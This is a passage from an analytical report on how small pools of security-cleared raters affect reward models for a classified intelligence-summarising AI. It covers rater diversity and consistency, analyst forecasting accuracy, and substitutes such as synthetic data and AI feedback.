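For comparison, women made up 46.8 percent of the US civilian labour force, and minorities made up 39.5 percent of the federal workforce. Neither source covers political views or religion, which may matter as much as ethnicity when a rater judges how much danger to civilians is acceptable.

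The people who would label intercepts are probably less diverse than these averages suggest. ODNI found Black and Hispanic staff under-represented in analysis and in "processing and exploitation", the work of turning collected material into something an analyst can use. The share of minorities also falls with rank, from 35.1 percent in the lowest grades to 15.8 percent in the most senior, so an agency that wants its most experienced people as raters will tend to get a less diverse group. Even if chosen at random, a group of six raters from the whole intelligence workforce would include nobody from a minority about 16 percent of the time, and a group of six from the senior ranks about 36 percent.

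Vetting could narrow the pool further, but there is little evidence that its final decisions do. Lo and colleagues found that in each ethnic group, between 1.3 and 1.6 percent of people under review received a formal notice that officials might deny or revoke their clearance. About 0.5 percent of both men and women received unfavourable decisions. Service members born abroad fared no worse than others, which matters for the intercepts because some of the best linguists grew up speaking the language in another country. The one exception was that American Indian and Alaska Native women were 21.5 percent more likely than white women to have some negative outcome, but with about 60 such comparisons between ethnic groups, around three would look significant by chance.

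This kind of study is rare because officials record race at hiring but not during vetting, as RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2021) explains. Lo and colleagues had to match hiring and vetting records by social security number. They did not examine whether some groups wait longer for a decision, and a delay of several months could keep someone out of a labelling project even if they were eventually cleared. RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* identifies questions on the forms and wording in the guidelines that could introduce bias.

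Outsiders now have less data on the makeup of the federal workforce. In April 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources department, removed race data on about 2.3 million employees from its website, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employee Race Data Wiped From Federal Human Resources Website* (2025). Its new site also leaves out gender, ethnicity and disability, and OPM attributes these omissions to executive orders and memos. Agencies must still collect ethnicity and race data from new staff, but OPM has told them not to use it in workforce planning or recruitment. The removed data covered federal civilian employees with or without security clearances.

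The latest report on intelligence staff known to be public is the 2023 edition. ODNI's diversity office prepared it, and ODNI announced in *First 100 Days* (2025) that it had eliminated its diversity programmes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that ODNI also closed the human capital office, which had helped to collect the data.

### Predicting raters the model never learned from

InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with about 40 contractors, is an early example of a model with a narrow rater pool. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75 percent.

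Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had only learned these people's tastes by dividing the contractors into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had left out each group once. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by contractors in the group left out. Guessing would get 50 percent right, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters.

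These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy. The left-out group had passed the same screening as everyone else, and although the separate set had not, OpenAI found them through the same two companies. The experiment is good evidence that labels carry over to similar people, but weak evidence that labels from American intelligence analysts would carry over to, for example, an allied army's officers or the public.

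An agency could run the same test on its six analysts without collecting new labels, by training a reward model on five analysts' labels and predicting the sixth's. If the model predicted one analyst's labels badly, a manager could ask whether that person had unusual tastes or knew something the others didn't. The test would not reveal a mistake that all six shared.

Labels also depend on what the raters are told to do. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. An analyst might well choose the smooth summary of the shipment call under the first instruction and the cautious one under the second.

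Other researchers have changed the weight given to each group of raters after labelling. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two such methods. In "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, software models every rater in the dataset, and the developer then chooses which groups should decide a case and in what proportions. When the developers took proper account of minority groups' views on toxic comments, the classifier's measured performance fell, because no single answer could satisfy everyone. A method from Ramesh and colleagues (2024) gives priority to the groups that the model serves worst. Both methods need labels from the groups in question, so if nobody in a compartment holds a certain view, the agency cannot recover it by reweighting the raters it has.

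### Raters who contradict themselves

Knowing a rater's background is useful only if the rater's answers reflect a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether they do, using two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person had rated identical or very similar items. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By that measure, 20 percent of pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

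In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases like this, in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical text. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57 percent of them. In another 32 percent, the rater seemed to have made up a preference on the spot, depending on what came to mind. Analysts who compare two accurate summaries of a phone call may also lack a settled preference. They still choose one because the labelling software prompts them to, and the reward model is trained on that choice as if it were a preference.

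Inconsistent raters also affected the results of PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

For example, suppose five people score a prompt 70, 65, 45, 30 and 20, and a score above 50 means "harmful". The majority verdict is "not harmful", by three to two. If the people who gave 30 and 20 are the inconsistent ones, removing them changes the verdict to "harmful", by two to one. A pool of six is just as vulnerable, and it can't easily spare two members.

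The original verdicts for those 18.6 percent may still have been right. Part of the pattern may come from the scale. Someone who gives almost everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep strict raters and remove moderate ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. The safer conclusion is that a harm verdict from a small pool can depend heavily on which raters are in it.

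Raters' demographic traits, ideology and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in their consistency. An agency therefore couldn't find consistent raters by recruiting a certain type of person. It would have to test them, for example by repeating items. These results also give no reason to expect cleared staff to be more consistent than anyone else. Background may still affect the ratings themselves, because groups that are equally consistent can disagree with each other.

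### Experts and lay raters

Some of the inconsistency seems to come from a lack of knowledge. One PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score, 100, to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A nuclear engineer would probably notice immediately that the two requests are much the same, but a lay rater may react to the word "alarms". Across all the pairs the team considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

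This fits the older study of a telephone banking system, in which specialists in that kind of system found far more faults than novices did. When outsiders cannot interpret the material, a narrow pool of knowledgeable people is very likely better than a broad pool that has to guess.

Knowledge seems to help less when raters must choose the better of two acceptable answers. Ouyang and colleagues report that their screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and contractors who had not gone through OpenAI's screening agreed 77.3 percent of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, although they presumably understood the project's aims better than contractors did. The comparison is rough because the three groups did not all do the same task, but it shows no sign that expertise makes raters agree more about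 which answer is better.

Survey research reviewed by Ghafouri and colleagues has found that even well-informed people may have no stable view on a question they haven't considered before. An imagery analyst with 20 years' experience may identify a vehicle the same way every time, but give different answers from week to week about how many bystanders would be too many.

### Three roles for a rater

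Whether a narrow pool of raters is a problem depends on why the developer asks people for ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can have.

Raters may stand in for designers who have no time to judge every answer themselves. Their job is then to choose what the designers would have chosen, and the designers can overrule them. InstructGPT's developers used raters this way. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened contractors for agreement with them. Coyne argues that complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced when raters have this role.

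Raters may instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. To check whether a medicine dose is correct, the developer needs people who know about medicines, and agreement between them is a good sign. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, the developer needs a sample of the people it might offend. Averaging their ratings loses information, because their disagreement is part of the answer.

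In the third role, raters have authority. Their choice counts because of who they are, as a jury's verdict does, and the developer should follow it even when it disagrees. Coyne argues that raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their choices. A cleared pool cannot meet the first condition, because officials choose its members for trustworthiness and need to know.

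Coyne does not discuss military tools, but the distinction is useful for them. Suppose that a model helps officers plan air strikes. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. One recommendation to strike now could raise all of these questions:

| Question | Role of the rater | Who should answer | Cost of a narrow pool |
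|---|---|---|---|
| Is the vehicle a fuel truck? | Evidence about a fact | People trained on such images | Low, unless they all learned the same mistake |
| Does the plan follow the commander's orders? | Extension | Officers and lawyers who know the orders | Low |
| What might the strike do to people nearby? | Evidence about a fact | Weapons experts, and people who know how the residents live | Moderate to high |
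| How much risk to civilians is proportionate? | Authority, within the law | People with a mandate to decide | High |

The question about people nearby is factual, but answering it still requires a varied pool of raters. Coyne draws on the idea that people in a situation can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss. A weapons expert can estimate the blast radius, but someone from the town may know that families sleep on the roof in summer, or that the truck also supplies the hospital's generator.

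A calculation shows how the mix of raters affects a model. If a share w of the labels comes from officers and the rest from outsiders, the share of all labels that favour a given answer is

P = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of officers and outsiders who favour it. Suppose that officers identify the vehicle correctly 95 percent of the time and outsiders 60 percent. Suppose also that 70 percent of officers would strike now rather than wait, and 30 percent of outsiders would.

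RLHF can then exaggerate the majority's view. The training that Ouyang and colleagues used rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. If there are only two possible answers, the starting model gives each equally often and training works perfectly, the trained model will advise a strike with probability

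1 / (1 + e^(−g/β)), where g = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here g is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. The table's last column uses a β of 0.2. All the inputs are invented.

| Labels from outsiders | Vehicle labels that are correct | Labels in favour of striking now | How often the trained model advises a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% | 66% | 96% |
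| 50% | 78% | 50% | 50% |

Adding outsiders only makes the labels for the vehicle worse. If all the raters are officers and they split 70–30 on the strike, the trained model almost always gives the same advice, and an officer using it would have no hint that three in ten raters disagreed. Adding a few outsiders barely changes this, because the training still follows the majority.

Coyne's main recommendation is to split the labelling into separate questions and choose the raters for each one. This would suit a cleared pool well. If analysts only answer "Which recommendation is better?", nobody can tell whether they judged the truck or the risk to the people around it.

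### Should military users set the preferences?

Many officers would reply that a military tool should reflect the preferences of its users, who know what a usable answer looks like under pressure and have to live with the results. Outsiders may misunderstand the task. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with InstructGPT, whose raters had not written the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted. That problem largely disappears if the analysts who read the intercept summaries also label them.

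The reply is convincing about format and style. If analysts want three lines with the day of the shipment first, outsiders have no grounds to object. The reply is also fairly convincing about facts that only cleared people can check, but there the users' knowledge is what matters, and their preferences can conflict with it. A busy analyst may prefer a summary that says the shipment leaves on Thursday, even though the man on the phone said only that it might.

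Military users also differ among themselves. The Navy-connected population is mostly in uniform and under 40, while the intelligence agencies' figures cover only civilians. A contractor who labels data in Virginia may have little in common with an officer who uses the model at sea. An agency that wants its users' preferences has to sample those users, because the people cleared for a labelling project may not represent them.

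The reply fails on risk to civilians, partly for a reason found in the Pentagon's own position. The Pentagon objected when Anthropic added its own rules to those of Congress, the courts and the president. By the same reasoning, six analysts should not add theirs. Their job is to act for accountable officials by applying the limits those officials have set. If the orders don't settle a case, the analysts should send it back to someone with the authority to decide. Otherwise their personal tolerance for risk becomes the model's policy without anyone's approval.

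Coyne warns that developers may present raters' judgements as independent while keeping control of the result. A programme office could choose raters who share its views and later say that experienced officers had approved the model's behaviour. The raters would then appear responsible for a decision the office had made.

An agency could also test whether its officers' preferences are stable enough to defer to by showing them the same strike decision twice, some weeks apart and in different words. If their answers changed as much as the PluriHarms ratings did, a reward model trained on them would learn the effects of the questions' wording along with any military judgement. The agency could put the same decision to civilians as well, because they can judge how many bystanders' lives destroying a fuel truck is worth without seeing classified images of it.

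## Tests of intelligence analysts as judges

The closest evidence on how cleared raters might perform comes from tests of two tasks that intelligence analysts do. One is grading written reports against official standards, which resembles checking a summary. The other is forecasting, where answers can eventually be checked against what happened. The parallel is weak in places, because neither task is preference labelling and the people who graded the reports were not analysts.

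### Grading reports against the official standards

US intelligence agencies adopted written standards for analysis after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Intelligence Community Directive 203 lists nine "tradecraft" standards, such as describing how good the sources are, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. An ombudsman at ODNI is responsible for ensuring that reports comply, according to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018). ODNI's reviewers use a rubric, a detailed scoring guide based on the standards, which an agency could adapt to grade the intercept summariser.

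*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who use this rubric agree with each other. Fifteen raters graded the same 64 reports over four days. All had or were studying for research degrees in the arts and humanities, and they had experience marking essays. None of the material was secret. Test users of an online reasoning platform, including some junior analysts from an intelligence organisation, wrote the reports about four invented problems. The raters spent two hours practising on sample reports and settling their differences, then worked without discussing their grades.

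| Raters whose scores are averaged | Reliability (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

By the convention the researchers used, reliability below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and above 0.75 is excellent. They therefore recommend using at least three raters per report and treating any single assessor's grade with extreme caution. Three is a bare minimum because the 95 percent interval for groups of three ran from 0.42 to 0.80. The figures are close to what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from the single-rater value.

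With three raters for each of the 33,000 comparisons, each of the six analysts would need about 34 weeks. Improving the rubric might take less work than adding raters. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped the criterion on the use of visual information, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as high as that of six raters using the full rubric.

Some raters complained of "box-ticking", because the rubric rewarded a report for having a feature even if the feature was poor, and one said that a report could score highly without answering the question. One criterion is called "Makes accurate judgments and assessments", but it scores how firmly a report states its judgements, with 0 for an unclear judgement, 1 for a conditioned one and 2 for an unconditioned one. On this criterion, "The shipment leaves on Thursday" would probably beat "Shipment possible Thursday; depends on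 permit." The cautious summary should regain points elsewhere for explaining uncertainty, but an agency that trained a reward model on these scores would still reward some false confidence.

Professional reviewers might agree more than these raters did, since they know the standards better. But real reports are harder to grade than self-contained puzzles, and Marcoci and colleagues don't claim to know which effect is larger.

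### How accurate are analysts' forecasts?

The best evidence that analysts can judge well comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability in internal versions of their reports. Two outside experts determined what had happened, and agreed on 90 percent of a sample that both assessed.

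In 94 percent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.074. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Forecasting the average rate of such events every time would have scored 0.240.

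When one event had happened and another had not, senior analysts gave the higher probability to the one that happened about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent for junior analysts. This supports using senior analysts as raters for factual questions, although the senior ranks of US intelligence are also the least diverse.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence: things they called likely happened even more often than they had said. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a formula that pushes each probability f towards 0 or 1:

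t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

The best value of a was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75 percent into one of 92 percent. The average gap between the probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. This implies that the Brier score would fall by about a fifth, to 0.060, with no new information or extra work by analysts. However, the researchers tested the formula on the same forecasts they had fitted it to. They warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

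Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied in *Judging political judgment* that the questions may have been easy. More than half of the forecasts were almost perfect, and 96 percent concerned events less than a year away. Experts rated the questions' difficulty afterwards, so hindsight could have influenced them. Mandel and Barnes had also left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and forecasts without numbers, but when they added each group back using cautious assumptions, the score rose only to 0.090 and 0.097 respectively.

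The objection about difficulty is a good reason not to rank these analysts against other forecasters, but the finding that their probabilities were highly informative still holds. However, a manager and sometimes several colleagues contributed to each forecast, so the result is better evidence about reviewed forecasts than about labels from an analyst working alone.

A later Canadian review, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), found the same pattern across roughly ten years of research. It reported high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts had used numbers, but accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own interpretations of words for probability. The same problem could affect the intercept summaries. Two analysts may agree that the caller said he "might" ship on Thursday but disagree about whether a summary that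 says "probably" is faithful to what he said.

### Cleared analysts against an open crowd

The Canadian results don't show how much access to secrets helped, because nobody without access answered the same questions. A US comparison came closer to showing this. From autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, analysts forecast world events on a classified prediction market, where people trade shares in possible outcomes and the price is the forecast. Members of the public answered many of the same questions for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament sponsored by the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA.

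In an unpublished 2015 paper, Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of intelligence analysts on 139 questions. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the analysts' forecasts, according to *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. The company had gone further in its marketing, where *Superforecasters* (2021) described the project's elite forecasters as "over 30% more accurate" than analysts with access to classified information.

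Goldstein's data cannot support that claim. The winning method combined elite forecasters with ordinary ones, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that the company has no data comparing individual "Superforecasters" with individual analysts. The most detailed public review is by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two names are forum usernames. Their account of Goldstein's results shows how much depended on the way the forecasts were combined:

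| Forecasters | Information | How the forecasts were combined | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared analysts | Public and secret | Market | 0.23 |
| Open crowd | Public | Market | About the same as the analysts' market |
| Open crowd | Public | Simple average | Notably worse than the analysts' market |
| Open crowd | Public | Best weighted method | 0.15 |

The best method gave more weight to people with a good record and relevant expertise, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, much as Mandel and Barnes did. Nobody did this for the analysts. If it had helped them as much as it helped the crowd, most of the gap would have disappeared. An experiment described in *Are markets more accurate than polls* supports this explanation. Its participants stated a probability before each trade, and these probabilities, when combined, predicted events at least as well as the market price.

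Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, which can favor a method that was only lucky. They replied that several other methods came within 2 percent of it, so luck probably explains little of the margin.

Good Judgment has a better reply on the role of talent. The following year, its Superforecasters had their own market, which did about as well as the weighted method on the same questions. Carefully chosen people may therefore benefit less from weighting. But nobody compared that market with the analysts' market.

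The questions and the participants also raise doubts about the comparison. Good Judgment does not know which 139 of that year's 161 tournament questions went to the analysts. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, replied to the user technicalities and colleagues that analysts chose which questions to answer. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, could have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. Classified markets also have few traders, which makes their prices less reliable. Another commenter, Tim Oliver, noted that the open forecasters received $150 in gift cards for a year's work, and asked whether payment explained the difference. No one has separated these effects.

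The scoring may also have favoured the crowd. It averaged daily errors over the life of a question, which rewards overstating the chance that the event will happen when a question can end early. The project's polled forecasters had an incentive to exploit this, but traders in the two markets did not.

The Canadian analysts appear to have forecast fairly well. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains that tournament researchers add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so their scores run from 0 to 2. On that scale the Canadians' 0.074 becomes 0.148. If Goldstein's team used the same scale, this is almost identical to the open crowd's best result. Tetlock and Mellers likewise reported that their best teams scored about the same as the Canadians over similar periods. The comparison is loose because the groups answered different questions, but it is evidence against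 the idea that cleared analysts are generally poor judges.

The two markets performed about equally well, so there is no sign that access to secrets gave the analysts an advantage on these questions. That may be because newspapers covered the events well, or because the analysts traded too little for their market's prices to reflect what they knew. Another possibility, which Ruhl bases on experiments by Travers and colleagues, is that people give information more weight when they believe it is secret. An analyst who does this might prefer a summary that quotes a secret source to a more accurate one that relies on a newspaper.

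This result applies only to forecasting, because outsiders still cannot check a summary against an intercept.

### Rank, blame and agreement

Averaging works best when raters judge independently. Marcoci and colleagues had supervisors in the room to keep the grades independent. Independence may be harder to maintain in a small compartment, where the six analysts may sit at neighbouring desks and one of them may write the others' performance reviews.

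Suppose each analyst's score contains an independent random error with a variance of 1. The average of six scores then has an error variance of 1/6, or 0.17. Now suppose that one of the six is the chief, and the other five move their scores halfway towards the chief's. The chief's error counts for 58 percent of the average, and the variance rises to

(3.5/6)² + 5 × (0.5/6)² ≈ 0.38

The six analysts' scores now provide less information than the scores of three independent analysts would. They are also closer together, so a manager who measured only agreement would conclude that the labelling had improved.

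No one knows how strongly cleared reviewers defer in this way, and the evidence on social pressure in intelligence work is mostly indirect. Mandel and Barnes think their analysts were underconfident partly because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers. The analysts were more cautious on topics that mattered more to policy, which fits this explanation but could have other causes. Raters under similar pressure might favour heavily qualified summaries on important subjects, and a model trained on their choices would learn to hedge where its readers most need a clear answer.

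Blame can push judgements in either direction. Tetlock and Mellers say that agencies follow a crude rule after public failures: "Whatever you do next time, don't make the last mistake." If the summariser missed a warning in March, analysts might reward every alarming summary in April. The reward model would then learn from both months' labels, although the analysts had become no better at telling real warnings from false ones.

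Deference to senior people has also affected which methods agencies use. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies relied on the "common sense" of prestigious insiders instead of properly testing training and analytic techniques. They suggest that some of the official methods may make analysis worse.

One of those methods is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) reports that earlier experiments with British analysts found little sign of that bias. Agencies should therefore be slow to assume either that cleared raters are biased or that a training course has cured them. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that the tradecraft standards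 could become a "performative" exercise. Marcoci's raters made a similar complaint.

No known public experiment has tested whether people grade a colleague's work more leniently because they fear losing their clearance or their place in a compartment. The fear would be reasonable, since losing either could end a career. Deference to a chief would be easier to test for than fear. An agency could have analysts grade the same summaries twice, before and after seeing the chief's score.

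### From forecasts to model answers

The published test that comes closest to checking a summary was a by-product of another forecasting study. Five experienced analysts read intelligence reports and estimated the probability that each report implied for particular events. They were supposed to set aside their own opinions. The psychologist David Mandel later found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of these readings and the accuracy of the analysts' personal forecasts.

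Five people are too few to establish much, and the study's researchers published a response. But the result suggests that analysts may partly read their own beliefs into a text. An analyst who is sure the smugglers always sail on Thursdays may accept a summary that says so, even though the man on the phone was less definite. Even an excellent forecaster could therefore be poor at judging whether a summary is faithful.

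There is even less evidence on AI-written reports. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* presents a research question from an Air Force intelligence unit about how to check whether a model's summaries meet Directive 203, but it gives no results. There is no known public experiment in which intelligence analysts grade AI-written products. Language models write fluently and can easily supply the headings and caveats that earn points on a rubric, so the box-ticking problem may be worse for their summaries than for people's.

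An agency could test how well its analysts catch the summariser's errors with a method like the one in *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* (2022). The researchers wrote a scenario in which every intelligence report had a correct importance score from 1 to 5, and they counted a miss when an analyst gave a low score to a report that deserved a 4 or 5. The agency could plant errors in 50 of 200 summaries, changing a "might" to a "will" or dropping a name, and count how many the analysts caught. Placing each faulty summary beside a faithful but clumsier one would also show how often analysts choose the smoother summary despite the error, which forecasting scores can't measure.

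## Synthetic data, AI feedback and other substitutes for cleared raters

If six analysts can't label everything the intercept summariser needs, the agency can get some of the judgements in other ways. It could give uncleared people material that resembles the intercepts, have a model do the judging, make the intercepts less secret, or let outsiders run tests on data they never see. Developers and governments have tried most of these ideas, but nearly all the public trials used data that were never classified.

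### Unclassified stand-ins

Commercial satellite photographs can stand in for images from spy satellites, and wiretaps played in open court could stand in for classified intercepts. Uncleared raters label this public material and developers train on it, so cleared raters start with a model that already does much of the task. The Pentagon planned to train on unclassified data before any classified data.

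No known public study measures how well a model trained on commercial images performs on classified ones, or whether raters' judgements carry over. If c is the share of real cases that resemble the stand-ins, the model's accuracy on the real data is

c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₂

where a₁ is its accuracy on the familiar cases and a₂ its accuracy on the rest. Suppose that 80 percent of the intercepts resemble the court wiretaps, and that the summariser is right on 95 percent of those and 50 percent of the others. Its real accuracy is 86 percent, but a test on wiretaps alone would give 95. The unfamiliar fifth probably includes much of what made the intercepts secret, such as the smugglers' newest code words.

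Rehearsing a confidential AI test with public stand-ins can hide a problem that the real material would expose. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 rehearsal by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data one cannot see. The test was designed so that neither the institute nor Anthropic would see the other's material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The rehearsal worked, but when Google tried the method on one of its own models two years later, some of the code was proprietary and the team could not replace it within the project. The rehearsal could not have revealed this problem because GPT-2's design is public.

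The agency could test with fairly little work whether the linguists' judgements of wiretaps carry over to real intercepts. Uncleared linguists and the six analysts would label the same 300 pairs of wiretap summaries, and the analysts would then label 300 pairs from real intercepts. With one analyst per pair, this would take 50 hours in all. If a reward model trained on the linguists' labels predicts the analysts' choices on the wiretaps but not on the intercepts, the wiretaps lack something important. If it fails on both, the linguists are the wrong raters.

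### Synthetic calls and documents

Where no public equivalent exists, a model can read the intercepts and write imitations. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, tested how much useful knowledge survives this step. They invented a world of fictional creatures, so that no model could know the answers beforehand, and spread each tested fact across about 200 records. They trained a generator on some 200,000 records and had it write synthetic ones. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on the synthetic text and asked it questions. A second version of the test used recent news. The results for a model with 4 billion weights were:

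| Training data | Correct answers, fictional world | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary synthetic text | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Private synthetic text, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Private synthetic text, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Ordinary synthetic text worked almost as well as the originals. This is a problem for an agency that wants to release the text, because a foreign intelligence service could learn the same facts from it that the model did.

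The private versions in the table used differential privacy, the defence described earlier for fine-tuning. The version that Liu and colleagues used adds a second number, δ. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, M is the program that produces the synthetic text, and S is any set of possible outputs, the guarantee is

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails, and with 200,000 records the team set it at about 1.5 in a million.

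To meet the guarantee, the training software limits how far any one record can move the model's weights, then adds random noise. If a record calls for a change g, the software scales it to

g × min(1, C / |g|)

so that its length never exceeds C. Suppose C is 1. A routine sentence that calls for a change of length 2 loses half its influence, while a sentence with an unfamiliar name, which calls for a change of length 10, loses nine-tenths. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why names and numbers disappear.

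Accuracy fell from 92.5 to 13.7 percent even at an ε of 100, a privacy guarantee so weak that it allows a single record to change a probability by a factor of more than 10^43. At an ε of 10, the model trained on synthetic news did worse than the model with no extra training. Training the generator privately also took about five times as much computing.

The private text still looked right. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely two bodies of text resemble each other, the fictional-world text scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at an ε of 10. This may be good enough for the summariser, because an imitation call that names the wrong port can still teach it to keep the word "might". But the speech also has to sound real, and *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) reports a loss of quality after examining the length, vocabulary and grammar of such text.

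A more basic difficulty is that the guarantee protects individual records. This suits a hospital, which wants to hide each patient but keep what hundreds of patients have in common, so Liu and colleagues argue that no reasonable setting should erase a fact that hundreds of independent records support. For the agency, a port that the smugglers mention in 300 calls may be what it needs to hide. The agency could choose a larger unit to protect, a choice that *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) treats as the starting point for private text. But if the unit were everything about one smuggling network, Bhatt and colleagues' objection to protecting whole groups of records would apply.

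*DP-RFT* (2026) describes a way to train a generator without exposing individual private records to it. The generator writes samples, and a signal computed from the private collection rewards the better ones. This would reduce what the generator can memorise, though the signal still comes from classified data. In Britain, the defence laboratory Dstl commissioned a review of privacy-preserving synthetic data. The review, prepared by Pilgrim (2020) at BAE Systems, aimed to make sensitive data easier to share for research.

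### Who clears the imitations

By default, imitations of classified intercepts are classified, just as the summaries are. According to training slides from the National Academies, this rule, called derivative classification, covers anything "generated in a new form" from a marked source. The slides list three authorised sources for such decisions: a classification guide, a properly marked document and a contract security form. A mathematical guarantee, expressed as a value of ε, is not among them. Before anyone could release synthetic calls on the strength of such a guarantee, an official with original authority, the power to classify information in the first place, would presumably have to add a rule to a classification guide for when such calls are unclassified.

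Somebody must read the imitation calls to check them for secrets. At two minutes each, reading 10,000 calls takes 333 hours. Reading a random 300 takes 10 hours, but if none of them contains a secret, the true rate across all 10,000 could still be about 1 percent, or 100 calls. The reader also needs to know the real intercepts, because only someone who knows them will notice that a supposedly invented boat is real.

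The same readers have to judge whether the imitations are realistic. Experts helped produce the synthetic prompts for the nuclear classifier, but the prompts still didn't reflect how people talk about the news. An agency could tolerate some unrealistic imitation calls if it used them only for outside red-teaming, but a summariser trained on them would learn their peculiarities.

### AI feedback from written principles

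In AI feedback, a model compares or reviews outputs by following written principles. A principle for the summariser might be "Prefer the summary that keeps every condition the speaker stated." A second model on the classified network reads the intercept and the two summaries and picks one of the summaries, and the reward model learns from that choice. The data never leave the network, so nobody has to clear them for release.

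AI judges work well on ordinary conversation. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites an earlier finding that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, though on different material.

Agreement in expert work is often lower. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), AI judges assessed whether passages picked out by software explained the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers compared their verdicts with a legal expert's using kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

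κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

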